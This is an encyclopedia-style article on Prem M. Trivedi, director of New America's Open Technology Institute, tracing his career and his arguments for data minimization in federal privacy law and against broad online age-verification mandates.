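# Prem M. Trivedi: career and views on privacy and AI policy

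## Education and career

Prem M. Trivedi is an American lawyer who works on technology policy. He directs the Open Technology Institute (OTI), the technology policy program of the Washington think tank New America. New America's *Who We Are* page listed him in that role in April 2026. He was previously OTI's policy director, a public policy advisor at Meta, and a lawyer at a small federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs for their effect on privacy.

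Trivedi has repeatedly called for American law to limit companies to the data they need to provide their product or service, a rule known as data minimization. He has also repeatedly argued that laws requiring people to prove their age online put everyone's privacy and security at risk. Since 2025 he has also written about AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, and the information they retain about those users.

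### Education, India and early legal work

The fullest account of Trivedi's career before OTI is *Prem M. Trivedi*, the biography on his fellowship page at American University Washington College of Law. He earned a BA, magna cum laude, from Columbia University and a JD from Harvard Law School, where he was also a Heyman Fellow. Heyman fellowships support Harvard law graduates who go into federal government service. The biography gives dates only for his work on India, which began in 2006, and his job at Meta, so the order of his other early posts is uncertain.

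In India, Trivedi took part in political reform initiatives through a non-governmental organization in Hyderabad. As a Fulbright Scholar, on the US government's exchange program, he researched student politics at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi, where several national politicians got their start in the student union. At the Centre for Policy Research, a think tank in the same city, he studied Indian military doctrine, the principles on which the armed forces plan to fight. He also wrote on Indian foreign policy and governance in these years, though his biography doesn't list the titles. He has stayed interested in India, and in May 2025 he reposted on the social network Bluesky a news story in which the Indian outlet The Wire accused the government of blocking its website.

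His other early work was also international. He was a consultant with the World Bank Group and a fellow with the Public International Law & Policy Group, a nonprofit that gives free legal help in peace negotiations and to countries coming out of conflict. He also worked in the international arbitration group of a global law firm, handling cross-border disputes that go before private tribunals instead of national courts. As American University describes them, none of these jobs had much to do with technology. His first job clearly focused on privacy was in the federal government.

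### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is an independent executive branch agency whose job is to see that the government balances its efforts to prevent terrorism with privacy and civil liberties. The president nominates its five members, who come from both parties, and the Senate confirms them. The board reviews programs and advises the agencies that run them, but it cannot order an agency to end one. Its influence depends on its access to classified material and on how persuasive its reports are. Its two best-known reports, both from 2014, dealt with the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records and with surveillance of foreigners' communications under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

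Trivedi held two titles at PCLOB, Counselor and Attorney-Advisor. According to PCLOB's *Board Staff* page, each member has one attorney who serves as that member's Counselor, and the remaining staff attorneys are Attorney-Advisors to the whole board. A Counselor helps one member reach and defend a view of a program, while an Attorney-Advisor has to produce legal work that members from both parties can use even when they disagree. Trivedi's biography doesn't name the member he served.

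His dates at PCLOB are not recorded, but he was there before he joined Facebook in December 2018. American University does not credit him with work on any particular board report, so it would be a mistake to attribute either of the 2014 reports to him.

Sharon Bradford Franklin moved from PCLOB to OTI before Trivedi did. She was PCLOB's executive director from 2013 to 2017 and, according to the agency's *Board Members* page, was also at one time OTI's policy director, a post Trivedi later held. The overlap makes sense because both organizations work on surveillance law, among other subjects. PCLOB reviews surveillance programs from inside the government, while OTI lobbies from outside to change the law. In 2020, for instance, OTI worked with congressional committees on a bill to reform Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the provision used for the phone-records program.

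Hendrix (2025) reported in *Watching the Watchers* that the second Trump administration removed all three of the agency's Democratic members within about a month of taking office.

### Meta, American University and Georgetown

Trivedi worked at Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) from December 2018 to February 2022. According to American University, he helped develop the company's strategic privacy priorities and advised teams on how to build products that protect privacy.

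In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook over its privacy practices and ordered the company to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before release. Trivedi's biography does not connect him to the settlement or the reviews that followed, but anyone who advised Facebook's product teams on privacy after that date worked under the order.

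The biography describes his duties there but not their results, so how much difference he made is unknown. It mentions no product that changed on his advice and no argument that he won or lost. He spent a little over three years close to the decisions he now wants the law to constrain, which is probably both a source of expertise and a reason for caution.

After Meta, or possibly near the end of his time there, he became a senior fellow in the Tech, Law, & Security Program at American University's law school, where he contributes to projects on national security, technology, privacy and speech. The biography lists Meta as a past job and doesn't mention OTI, which suggests that the fellowship began between the two jobs. He has kept the fellowship since, and his Bluesky profile lists it alongside his OTI title.

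He is also an adjunct professor at Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. American University describes his course as one on tech policy, law and political theory. His Tech Policy Press contributor page lists a seminar on governance in the digital age, which is probably the same class.

### The Open Technology Institute

Trivedi joined OTI between February 2022, when he left Meta, and May 2024, when he testified for OTI in the Senate on data minimization. On 24 February 2022, New America's press release *OTI Director Sarah Morris to Join NTIA as Senior Advisor* announced that Morris was leaving for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications. Chhaya Kapadia, OTI's chief of staff, became interim director. By September 2025, Lilian Coral, who is also New America's vice president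 for technology and democracy, was leading OTI.

According to Project Syndicate's *Prem Trivedi* page, Trivedi led OTI's research and advocacy as policy director. The page also carries a January 2025 commentary he wrote with Coral on a Texas age-verification law then before the Supreme Court. In April 2025 he was due to join a panel on a paper about designing a federal regulator for digital platforms, and in July he was due to host a discussion with Daniel Solove, a legal scholar who writes on privacy.

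New America, then called the New America Foundation, launched OTI in 2009 under Sascha Meinrath. The launch notice, Benton Institute's *New America Foundation Launches Open Technology Institute*, described plans for research, debate, fieldwork and new technology. OTI started with the practical work, which made it quite different from the organization Trivedi later joined. According to an anniversary report by the Open Technology Institute (2025), its first team consisted mainly of technologists who had written networking firmware and other software, together with staff who worked with users in the field.

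Their main product was Commotion, which OTI developed and released between 2011 and 2014. Commotion is software for wireless mesh networks, in which each device passes traffic for its neighbors, so a community can build its own network without a separate line to every building. Groups used it in Red Hook in Brooklyn, in Detroit and in Dharamshala, India. In 2013 OTI and Allied Media Projects, a Detroit organization, developed a role for residents called digital stewards. The stewards would build and maintain the local network, so that the technical knowledge would stay in the neighborhood after the outside engineers left.

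After 2014, OTI shifted from building networks to working on policy. Alan Davidson succeeded Meinrath as director that year, and Kevin Bankston followed him; both wanted OTI to do more in policymaking. OTI also expanded its policy work in response to Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency's mass surveillance, as Bankston was an expert on surveillance law. It replaced hands-on software development with research, coalition work and direct advocacy, but kept technologists on staff to work with the policy people.

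OTI says it played a key role in drafting the 2015 federal order on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The first Trump administration rescinded the order. OTI sued and argued the case in 2019, but the court declined to restore the rules, although it supported the right of states to make their own. When the federal government issued a new order in 2024, OTI joined its defense, but an appeals court struck the order down in early 2025.

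The other campaign, for a "broadband nutrition label", went better. In 2009 OTI proposed the label as a standard notice of what an internet plan costs and delivers. The Federal Communications Commission adopted the idea in 2016, the Trump administration abandoned it, Congress put it into law in 2021, and the labels reached the public in 2024. An anniversary report is written for friends and funders, so its claims of influence need some discounting, but the label's dates are easy to check. The fifteen years from proposal to practice are a fair indication of how slowly this work produces results, even when it succeeds.

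OTI's stated mission is to ensure that every community has equitable access to digital technology and its benefits. "Open" refers to hardware and software that people can use, study and adapt, and to communication free from censorship. OTI also aims to confront the harms of new technology, including surveillance and the corporate exploitation of personal data. Most of Trivedi's public statements and writing address these harms.

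The Open Technology Institute (OTI) and its projects have received funding over the years from technology companies including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Uber, as well as Facebook and Meta Platforms Technologies, which OTI lists separately. Other funders include internet providers such as Comcast, Charter and T-Mobile, whose business OTI's broadband campaigns directly affect. OTI has also received money from foundations including Ford, MacArthur, Knight, Hewlett and Open Society, and from public funders including the US State Department, the European Union and the Dutch foreign ministry. Another funder, the British company Yoti, sells online age checks, and OTI has published extensively on age verification.

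The list has no amounts or dates, so it doesn't show how far OTI depends on any one company, or whether Meta was giving money while Trivedi worked at either place. Trivedi came from Meta to direct an organization that has taken Meta's money, which raises an obvious question about independence. There is some evidence that OTI is independent. Since 2015, Ranking Digital Rights, a project that OTI counts as part of its own history, has produced seven indices assessing how technology and telecommunications companies' practices affect human rights. Data minimization, the rule Trivedi argues for most often, would also restrict the kind of data collection that Meta's advertising business depends on. An organization serving Meta's interests would be unlikely to choose that cause, though this doesn't settle the question.

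### Director, and the agenda of September 2025

OTI announced Trivedi's promotion to director at its fifteenth-anniversary event. Trivedi shared the news on Bluesky on 15 September 2025, writing "Thrilled to step into this role." An August notice had scheduled the event for 9 September, so the announcement may have come a few days before his post. Several biographies do not give his new title. Tech Policy Press still called him policy director in December 2025, as does an undated note on Project Syndicate. American University's page does not mention OTI.

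The anniversary report came out the same month over Coral's signature. It describes a "highly constrained policy environment" and sets out five lines of work for the coming years:

1. Openness, as a guiding principle for the internet, for AI models and for shared public data. OTI wants others to be able to inspect AI models and adapt them to their own needs, and it plans to help with computing resources, shared training data and technical standards that let systems work together. It had already pressed the case in Washington, where an NTIA report of July 2024 took up its recommendations on open models.
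2. Privacy and "pro-social" data use. OTI will go on lobbying for a comprehensive federal privacy law, which it calls "elusive", and will look for other ways forward in the meantime: a method for putting a value on privacy when weighing the costs and benefits of using data, wider adoption of privacy-enhancing technologies, and partnerships with immigrant, reproductive and LGBTQ rights groups.
3. Online safety, especially for children, women and immigrants. The plan is to bring empirical research to policymakers and to build on earlier work on age verification and digital identity.
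4. The infrastructure beneath the websites and apps that people see. This covers internet providers, the networks that store and deliver content, and the services that shield sites from floods of hostile traffic.
5. Fast and affordable broadband across the country, starting with the gaps in what policymakers know about access and use.

Trivedi inherited this program, having been OTI's policy director while it took shape. He began his time as director with a talk at the anniversary event on how OTI was thinking about "the future internet we want". It is unclear how much of the plan he wrote.

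The five lines cover much more ground than his own publications. On broadband, he has mostly spoken for the organization. In June 2025, for example, he shared OTI's positive response to a Supreme Court ruling that upheld key parts of the Universal Service Fund, the federal program that subsidizes phone and internet service. His paper on AI agents, which OTI published that November, draws on both the openness and the privacy work. His longest record is in privacy, from PCLOB through Meta to the Senate. He had gone to Congress to argue for the federal privacy law that OTI calls elusive.

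## The case for data minimization in federal privacy law

Under data minimization, companies may collect, use, share and keep only the data they need. A shop that needed an address for a delivery would have to delete the address once it had no further use for it.

American privacy law has mostly relied instead on notice and consent, in which a company describes its practices, usually in a privacy policy, and the user agrees to them. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) illustrated the difference at a congressional hearing, transcribed in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*. She doesn't expect a flashlight app to collect her location. She expects a weather app to collect it, but not to sell it to a dozen data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. Data minimization prohibits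 the flashlight app from collecting her location and the weather app from selling it, whereas notice and consent allows both if the apps' policies disclose them and she clicks "agree."

Data security means keeping data away from people who shouldn't have it. It overlaps with minimization but is different. The weather app could encrypt every record, never suffer a breach, and still sell its users' movements to brokers.

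### The testimony of May 2024

Trivedi argued for data minimization on 8 May 2024 before the Senate Commerce subcommittee responsible for consumer protection and data security. A month earlier, the Democratic chair of the full committee and the Republican chair of its House counterpart had released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), a national privacy bill built around minimization.

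*Statement of Prem M. Trivedi* (Trivedi, 2024) begins with how little people can see of the tracking around them. A website collects some data itself, such as a visitor's browser type and internet address. It also loads code from other companies, known as third parties, which can collect data too. Trivedi gives the example of a third party whose code runs on two websites. Suppose a news site and a pharmacy use the same outside company to count their visitors. When someone reads an article about diabetes on the news site, the company's code records the visit and leaves an identifier in the browser. When the same person looks up test strips on the pharmacy's site the next day, the code finds the identifier and links the two visits, without either site learning about the visit to the other. Data brokers can bundle records like these and sell them to insurers, credit bureaus or governments.

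People need special tools to find out which third parties a page loads code from, and then have to research what each company does. Trivedi thought this might be feasible for senate.gov, which loaded code from two third parties, but not for popular news sites that load code from dozens. Smartphone apps can similarly track people from one app to another.

People's agreement to tracking doesn't mean much if they can't see it. Trivedi noted that reading a year's privacy policies would take hundreds of hours, and that most Americans said in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey that they click "agree" without reading. He told senators that most privacy professionals do the same. Shorter, clearer policies would reduce the reading time, but visitors still couldn't learn from a pharmacy website's policy what a company tracking them there already knows about them from a news site.

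Trivedi concluded that companies should have the duty to limit data. He thought many small businesses would welcome this because they don't want to collect all the data they can but fear being at a disadvantage to competitors that do.

Trivedi also argued that minimization improves security, because hackers can't steal data a company doesn't have. James Lee of the Identity Theft Resource Center, which helps victims of identity crime, agreed. He counted 3,205 data compromises in 2023, affecting an estimated 353 million people, some of them more than once. The argument is hard to dispute, but it applies only to data that companies could do without. Hospitals, for example, have to keep medical records, which are among the records thieves would most want. The security benefit therefore depends on how much of the stolen data was unnecessary, which Trivedi did not estimate.

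He also argued that data minimization was a long-established and widely accepted idea. It grew out of principles in a 1973 US government report, and it is now part of privacy law in the European Union, Brazil and India. Google and Meta, his former employer, list it among their own principles. This is good evidence that companies can accept the idea, but weaker evidence that adopting it changes what they do. Trivedi cited a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 70 percent of 250 business leaders said their company had increased its data collection over the previous year. He responded that companies apply the principle inconsistently and that a federal law would require them all to follow it. He also called such a law a foundation for regulating AI.

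### Public opinion and security practices

Trivedi relied on Pew's 2023 finding that 72 percent of Americans, including 68 percent of Republicans and 78 percent of Democrats, want more regulation of what companies do with people's data. Majority support in both parties matters for a bill that needs votes from both. But the finding doesn't measure which regulation people want or what they would give up for it, so it doesn't establish Trivedi's further claim that most Americans are clear that the way forward involves data minimization.

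In a letter to Congress about a 2026 privacy bill, the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, cited a Consumer Reports finding that 86 percent of Americans support a federal law that truly limits data collection and use. The coalition was arguing for such limits, and support for them in principle may fall once people hear that a free service could start charging.

Minimization was only one of the practices that Trivedi wanted federal law to require. He also asked for rules under which companies would:

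- encrypt data when feasible, both in storage and in transit;
- give access only to the people who need it;
- use strong passwords together with a second proof of identity;
- review their data periodically and delete what they no longer need;
- adopt privacy-enhancing technologies, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing anything else;
- check regularly for weaknesses, install security updates, and divide their networks into separate segments.

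Trivedi wanted the law to leave some flexibility for organizations of different sizes. In his written statement, he said privacy-enhancing technologies should become the standard for processing data. He was more cautious in person, telling the senators that the technologies needed further study and standardization over time.

### Who decides what is necessary

Trivedi proposed testing whether data is "reasonably necessary" for the products and services a company offers, with further allowances for purposes such as security and fraud prevention. Senator Peter Welch of Vermont asked who would apply this test. In the exchange, which Hendrix (2024) published in *Transcript*, Trivedi said that the standard would come from legislation and should be both strong and flexible, and that small businesses could think hard about what data they really need. Welch objected that the law, not individual businesses,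 had to determine that. Trivedi agreed but said businesses should have some flexibility in how they comply. When Welch asked for a template, Trivedi pointed to APRA and offered to get back to him about small businesses.

This was the weakest part of his testimony. He had already told Senator Marsha Blackburn that Europe's General Data Protection Regulation arguably gives companies too much say over what minimization means. Yet under any necessity test, the first decision about which data is needed falls to the company, which knows its product best and profits from the data. A regulator or court can only review that decision afterward.

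The company's leeway depends largely on what the data must be necessary for. In a letter opposing APRA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, showed the subcommittee how the bill differed from state laws. Colorado, Tennessee and Texas require data to be reasonably necessary for a purpose that the company has disclosed or specified, while APRA would have required it to be necessary for a specific product or service. The flashlight app could meet the state standard by disclosing that it collects location for advertising, since location would be reasonably necessary for that purpose, but under APRA it would have to need location to work as a flashlight.

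Trivedi's formula uses the words "reasonably necessary," as the state laws do, but ties them to the product, as APRA did. That closes the larger loophole but leaves a smaller one, because companies describe their own products. A social network could define its service as a personalized feed and claim that it needs data on almost everything its users do online. A regulator could reject that description only if Congress gave it the authority and staff. Trivedi didn't address this at the hearing.

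### Objections to APRA

The Chamber accepted that minimization could be useful but thought APRA's version too strict. Its main example was data that one company gathers to provide a service and others later use to catch fraud or verify customers. Lee, who favored minimization, also worried that a careless limit could help identity thieves, because businesses need personal information to verify people's identities. Trivedi's written standard allowed for fraud prevention, which meets much of this concern, but it doesn't settle whether a company could pass its data on to others for that purpose.

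The other two witnesses also had reservations. Sam Kaplan of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, who had also served at PCLOB, said his company was still evaluating the draft, but he liked its allowance for security data, which the company analyzes to detect attacks. Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, a trade group, said there were questions about whether a fixed list of permitted purposes would become too narrow as technology changed. Trivedi's call for flexibility addresses that concern only in general terms.

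Parker and the Chamber also wanted federal law to preempt, or override, state privacy laws. The Chamber complained that APRA would displace only state rules "covered by" the federal law, a phrase that courts read more narrowly than "related to," and that the draft made too many exceptions. Some lawmakers from states with their own privacy laws objected that it would override too much. According to *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026), opposition to preemption from California and other states helped stop some of the recent federal bills.

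Trivedi agreed with businesses that a common standard was needed, and said the patchwork of state laws was especially hard on small companies. His own concern about preemption involved the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). APRA would have moved the FCC's authority over internet providers' privacy practices to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Leaders Express Reserved Support for American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) explained. Trivedi thought the FCC had deeper expertise, and pointed to its recent action against wireless carriers.

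The Chamber also objected to APRA's private right of action, which would have let individuals sue companies that broke the law. It expected abusive lawsuits and costly settlements. Parker told the senators that 88 percent of the suits under Illinois's biometric privacy law concerned employers' biometric time clocks, with no allegation of actual harm. Trivedi didn't discuss private lawsuits at the hearing. The Chamber also criticized APRA's effect on targeted advertising and customer loyalty programs. Any minimization rule worth having would probably reduce advertising based on tracking, so the two sides want different things on that point.

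### From APRA to the SECURE Data Act

APRA never became law, and neither did its 2022 predecessor, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which also contained a minimization rule. House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026, and a House subcommittee held a hearing on it on 3 June.

The new bill is much closer to what the Chamber had asked for in 2024. It follows the model that underlay 21 of the 22 state privacy laws at the time, according to the Business Software Alliance, a trade group. It has no private right of action, while APRA and the 2022 bill had limited ones, according to ITIF's *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills*. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said the preemption clause would override any state law that "relates to" the bill.

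Pallone called the proposed minimization rule notice and consent "by a different name," because companies could use data however they chose as long as they disclosed it. Fitzgerald agreed, saying that each of her eight-year-old's soccer teams requires parents to download an app, and that the only way to refuse the app's terms is to go without it. In her written testimony, Fitzgerald (2026) argued that weak rules combined with broad preemption would be worse than no federal law. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce called the rule reasonable, noting that Kentucky's legislature had unanimously passed a very similar law, which a Democratic governor signed.

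If Pallone and Fitzgerald are right about the text, the bill fails the test Trivedi set out in 2024. The company counting visitors for the news site and the pharmacy could continue as before if the disclosures were in order. But OTI doesn't appear to have published a position on the bill, and Trivedi did not testify in June.

By late September the bill's prospects were poor. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, told Quinlan that the chance of Congress passing a comprehensive consumer privacy law in 2026 was "vanishingly small." States have continued to pass privacy laws. New ones take effect in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama in 2027, and a broader one takes effect in Vermont in 2028.

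### Putting a value on privacy

Even without a new law, the FTC can act against business practices it considers unfair. It has to show that a practice causes substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Weighing the injury against the benefits is difficult when nobody has put a value on the privacy people lose.

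OTI took up the problem in a brief called *What's the Value of Privacy?* A later OTI filing credits the brief to Sydney Saubestre, a senior policy analyst there, not to Trivedi. In the passage that appears in The Living Library, Saubestre wrote that companies making record profits from personal data have good reason to hide what its use costs everyone else. She also accepted that there are legitimate reasons to share data, so she wanted a clearer account of both costs and benefits.

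A fuller version of the argument appears in *On Consumer Injuries and Benefits in the Data-Driven Economy* (2026), an Open Technology Institute and EPIC paper that Trivedi signed with Saubestre and EPIC's John Davisson and sent to the FTC. It begins by arguing that people's willingness to hand over data is poor evidence of what privacy is worth to them, though it is commonly taken to show that they place little value on their data. People can't foresee where the data will go, and often can't get a job or use a bank without giving it up.

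The three signatories wanted the FTC to count harms that fall outside the transaction between a company and its customer. These include fraud, the time people spend guarding against it, and their reluctance to speak freely when they are watched. They also include harm to third parties, such as the friends whose numbers are disclosed when someone uploads an address book. The agency would add up these harms across everyone affected, over time and through every later use of the data, because each disclosure can look trivial by itself. It would weigh them against the benefits of using the data, such as better services, but would also count the benefits of privacy, including innovation.

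The filing lists what to count but gives no formula or dollar figures, and it leaves open how to compare a small risk of fraud for millions of people with the value of a free app. The FTC's 1980 policy on unfairness is another obstacle because it generally excludes "speculative" and "subjective" harms. OTI and EPIC argued that Congress left out that restriction when it wrote the unfairness test into law in the 1990s, so the FTC could count such harms without waiting for a privacy act.

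## Age verification and its cost to privacy

Age verification laws require websites or apps to establish their users' ages before letting them in. Louisiana was the first state to require age verification for pornography, in 2023, and 25 states required it by January 2026, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Some states have since extended the requirement to social media and app stores.

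Sites have long relied on self-declaration, in which users enter a birth date or tick a box. This collects almost no data, but children can easily lie about their age. Age estimation infers a likely age or age range from a person's features or behavior. It can work without a name, but it's least useful for people close to the age limit. Age verification requires firmer evidence. In *App Stores vs. Platforms* (2025), Trivedi and three colleagues at the Open Technology Institute wrote that true verification currently requires a "hard identifier" such as a government ID or biometrics, so users often have to reveal who they are as well as how old they are.

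Trivedi's objection follows from his support for data minimization. A site that only needs to check whether a visitor is an adult receives a document showing the visitor's name, address and exact date of birth.

### The case against the Texas law

Texas passed its law, H.B. 1181, in 2023. It requires sites to verify every visitor's age if at least a third of their content is sexual material "harmful to minors." Visitors can show government ID or let the site check transactional data, such as mortgage or employment records.

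On 15 January 2025, the day the Supreme Court heard a challenge to the law, Project Syndicate published "Texas's Online Age-Verification Law Must Be Overturned", in which Trivedi and Coral urged the justices to protect internet users from the law's new privacy and security risks. Their February post with Sarah Forland and Nat Meysenburg, *App Stores vs. Platforms*, explains the risks. A site can't identify minors without checking adults too, so a rule meant for children requires everyone to hand over sensitive documents. Whoever does the checking then has a mass of data that hackers can steal and governments can demand. The post also raises free speech concerns, because adults have a constitutional right to see much of the restricted material, and some will probably give it up rather than send a driver's license to a pornographic site.

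Sites can hardly check minors' ages without checking everyone's. How much this harms privacy is less certain, because it depends on how a site checks ages and what it does with the data afterward. H.B. 1181 prohibits sites and their verification companies from keeping identifying information. That reduces the risk if they obey, but users can't easily tell whether they do.

### *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

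A federal trial judge ruled against the law, partly because he thought Texas had more effective and less restrictive ways to protect children, Tech Policy Press reported. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, then upheld the age checks. The Supreme Court also upheld them, 6–3, on 27 June 2025.

Much of the argument was about which test the law had to pass. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that its law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than it has to. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy, requiring that the law advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening "substantially more speech than necessary" (majority opinion, quoted in NTD's *Supreme Court Upholds Texas Law Aimed at Blocking Minors From Porn Sites*).

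Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, applied intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that states may keep sexually explicit material from children, that this power includes requiring proof of age, and that the burden on adults is therefore only incidental. He compared the checks to showing ID to buy alcohol and noted that pornographic sites and other industries already used the methods Texas had chosen. The challengers argued that parental filters would restrict less speech, but the majority answered that intermediate scrutiny doesn't require a state to choose the least restrictive option.

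Justice Elena Kagan wrote the dissent, arguing that making constitutionally protected speech harder for adults to reach because of its content was enough to require strict scrutiny. She also didn't consider the burden minor, since having to identify themselves can deter people from viewing lawful material.

Trivedi responded three days later in the Open Technology Institute's *SCOTUS' Decision to Uphold the Texas Age Verification Law* (2025). He argued that the Court had put Americans' privacy and security at risk by lowering the constitutional standard. He said that most age checks rely on IDs and that companies could store the ID information forever, lose it to hackers or sell it. He accused the majority of ignoring these risks.

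He has a good point about the comparison with alcohol. A store clerk glances at a license and hands it back, while a website may receive a copy and a record of what the visitor came to see. Other industries use the same methods, which shows that the methods are practical but not that they are safe. His complaint about the less strict test is a weaker objection to the result. OTI had long argued that the law failed strict scrutiny, but Kagan wrote that a law like it "might well pass" that test, according to Ballotpedia's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*. Strict scrutiny would still have made Texas explain why no less intrusive method would work as well, and evidence about privacy could have mattered to that question.

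EPIC (2025) took a middle position. It had asked the Court to leave room for age checks that respect speech and privacy rights. It thought the decision left that room but gave legislatures too little reason to require more private methods of checking age.

Trivedi also warned states against treating the decision as a "blank check." He read it as a narrow ruling about sexually explicit content. That reading has a sound legal basis, because the majority's reasoning depends on material that states may keep from minors but not from adults. Most of what people do on social media or download from an app store doesn't involve such material.

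### Age checks in the app store

The App Store Accountability Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025 by Senator Mike Lee and Representative John James, would move the age check to the app store. According to the Office of Senator Lee's *App Store Accountability Act*, stores with more than five million US users would have to verify ages, link each minor's account to a parent's, and get the parent's consent before the minor downloads or buys an app.

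The sponsors argue that app companies profit from keeping children on their phones, and that existing parental controls are ineffective and easy to get around. James said the bill would hold technology companies to the same standard as "local corner stores," in remarks quoted by AEI. Lee's office says the bill requires "privacy-protecting" methods and prohibits stores from keeping, sharing or selling data on users' age categories. It also cites a poll by the Digital Childhood Alliance, which campaigns for the bill, in which 88 percent of parents wanted stores to require parental approval for new apps. Parents who want that don't necessarily want stores to check every adult's age.

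On 1 May 2025 Trivedi criticized the bill in an OTI press release, saying its age checks would undermine people's rights, security and access to online spaces. His main objection was that all users would have to prove their age, even if they only wanted something without an age restriction, such as a weather app.

The February post had already argued that any checks should happen at the "service level," meaning on the site or app that carries the restricted material. It noted that a teenager can avoid an app-store check by opening the same service in a web browser. It also opposed checks by the device, which could give the operating system a more invasive view of what people do offline and could fail when a family shares a tablet.

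This put Trivedi at odds with his former employer. Meta, X and Snap had written to South Dakota legislators in support of app-store checks, while Apple wanted platforms to verify their own users. The post suggested that the social media companies wanted to avoid the cost and liability. Apple and Google have similar reasons to prefer that platforms do the checks, and OTI has taken money from companies on both sides.

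App-store checks have one privacy advantage that the post doesn't discuss. A store could check a person's age once, instead of a dozen apps each requiring a license. This advantage grows with the number of apps that would otherwise have to check. OTI's approach exposes far fewer people if the law restricts only pornography, but the difference shrinks if the law also restricts most social media. KGI's *Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance* (2026), from a research institute at Georgetown University, also concluded that the responsibility should stay with app developers.

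### Proving age without showing identity

OTI opposes broad age-check mandates, but it has proposed a way to make the checks less intrusive. Its July 2025 brief, *Exploring Privacy-Preserving Age Verification*, recommends zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a user is old enough without revealing anything else. Forland wrote the brief, according to Route Fifty's *Age verification needs better privacy protections, report says* (2025). Trivedi had supported the same approach in the February post, which he co-wrote.

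Suppose Maria, who is 34, wants to visit a site restricted to adults. Designs vary, but the process would go roughly like this:

1. Maria chooses a trusted organization that is separate from the site and proves her age to it once, for instance with her driver's license.
2. The organization puts a credential containing her date of birth on her phone. It signs the credential digitally, so that any change to it would be detectable.
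3. When Maria opens the site, the site asks her phone for proof that she is at least 18.
4. Her phone uses the credential to compute a proof that a trusted organization signed it and that the birth date in it is at least 18 years ago. The proof doesn't contain the date.
5. The site checks the proof mathematically and lets her in. It doesn't need to contact the organization that issued the credential.

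The site learns that Maria is over 18, but not her name, address or exact age. The organization knows who she is but not which site she visited, so neither has both her identity and her viewing history, the combination that would harm her most.

CNIL, the French data protection authority, has a working demonstration of a similar system, described in *Demonstration of a privacy-preserving age verification process*. The demonstration simulates a restricted website, a service that verifies ages, and an authority that certifies such services. Olivier Blazy, a computer scientist who helped design the French approach, told Scientific American that privacy risks remain but are "not worse" than those people already accept by going online.

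Even with a zero-knowledge proof, the site can see Maria's internet address and device details, which may be enough to identify her, and it can still ask for her name. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, raised both problems, according to Biometric Update's *Complexity, lack of standards holding back confidence in Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, and added that the proofs do little about the profiles data brokers already have. A data minimization rule would help with these problems, so Trivedi's two causes depend on each other more than they might seem to.

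In *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification*, Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi, researchers at the browser company Brave, also warned that a proof can reveal who issued the credential, and so roughly where its owner lives, and that repeated proofs can narrow down who someone is. For example, a site that checks the same teenager's age every day will learn her birthday when the answer changes from no to yes. AVPA, the trade association for age-check companies, replied to EFF that a well-designed system can stop issuers from seeing where people use their proofs and stop sites from linking them. That may be right, but users would have to rely on audits to know whether their system did this.

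Some people would also have trouble getting a credential. An adult without a current license or passport can't use an issuer that requires one. KGI's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) notes that many minors lack government ID, which makes a limit of 16 harder to enforce this way than a limit of 18. Parents could vouch for their children, but it is hard to prove that an adult is a particular child's parent, especially without compromising their privacy. OTI wants users to have a choice of methods and providers, which would help some of these people.

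Forland acknowledged in the brief that the technology was still at the proof-of-concept stage and needed more testing and common standards. According to AVPA, the international standards body ISO has since published a framework for age checks and guidance on using zero-knowledge proofs to protect privacy.

The political risk is harder to fix, because a more private check removes one objection to requiring age verification. The brief warned against using the technology to justify widespread age checks. EFF (2026) went further, titling a chapter of its guide "Zero-Knowledge Proofs Are Not A Solution to Age-Gating Mandates." OTI's plan would also create business for outside verification companies such as Yoti, one of OTI's funders.

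### The law in 2026

States have not read the Supreme Court's decision as narrowly as Trivedi hoped. Texas passed an app-store law much like the federal bill, with its main provisions due to take effect on 1 January 2026. The law sorts users into four age groups and requires a parent's consent for anyone under 18. In December 2025 federal judge Robert Pitman blocked it, comparing it to making every bookstore check customers' ages at the door. The Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce it in late May, and the Supreme Court declined to step in on 6 July (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). Apple began checking ages in Texas in June.

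None of this settles whether the law is constitutional. The Supreme Court gave no reasons. Sellers (2026) writes in *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks* that much depended on how the law should classify app stores when the Fifth Circuit heard the appeal in August. In a separate case, a Fifth Circuit panel in July partly upheld a block on a Texas law that makes companies filter content for underage users. The full court agreed in October to rehear that challenge.

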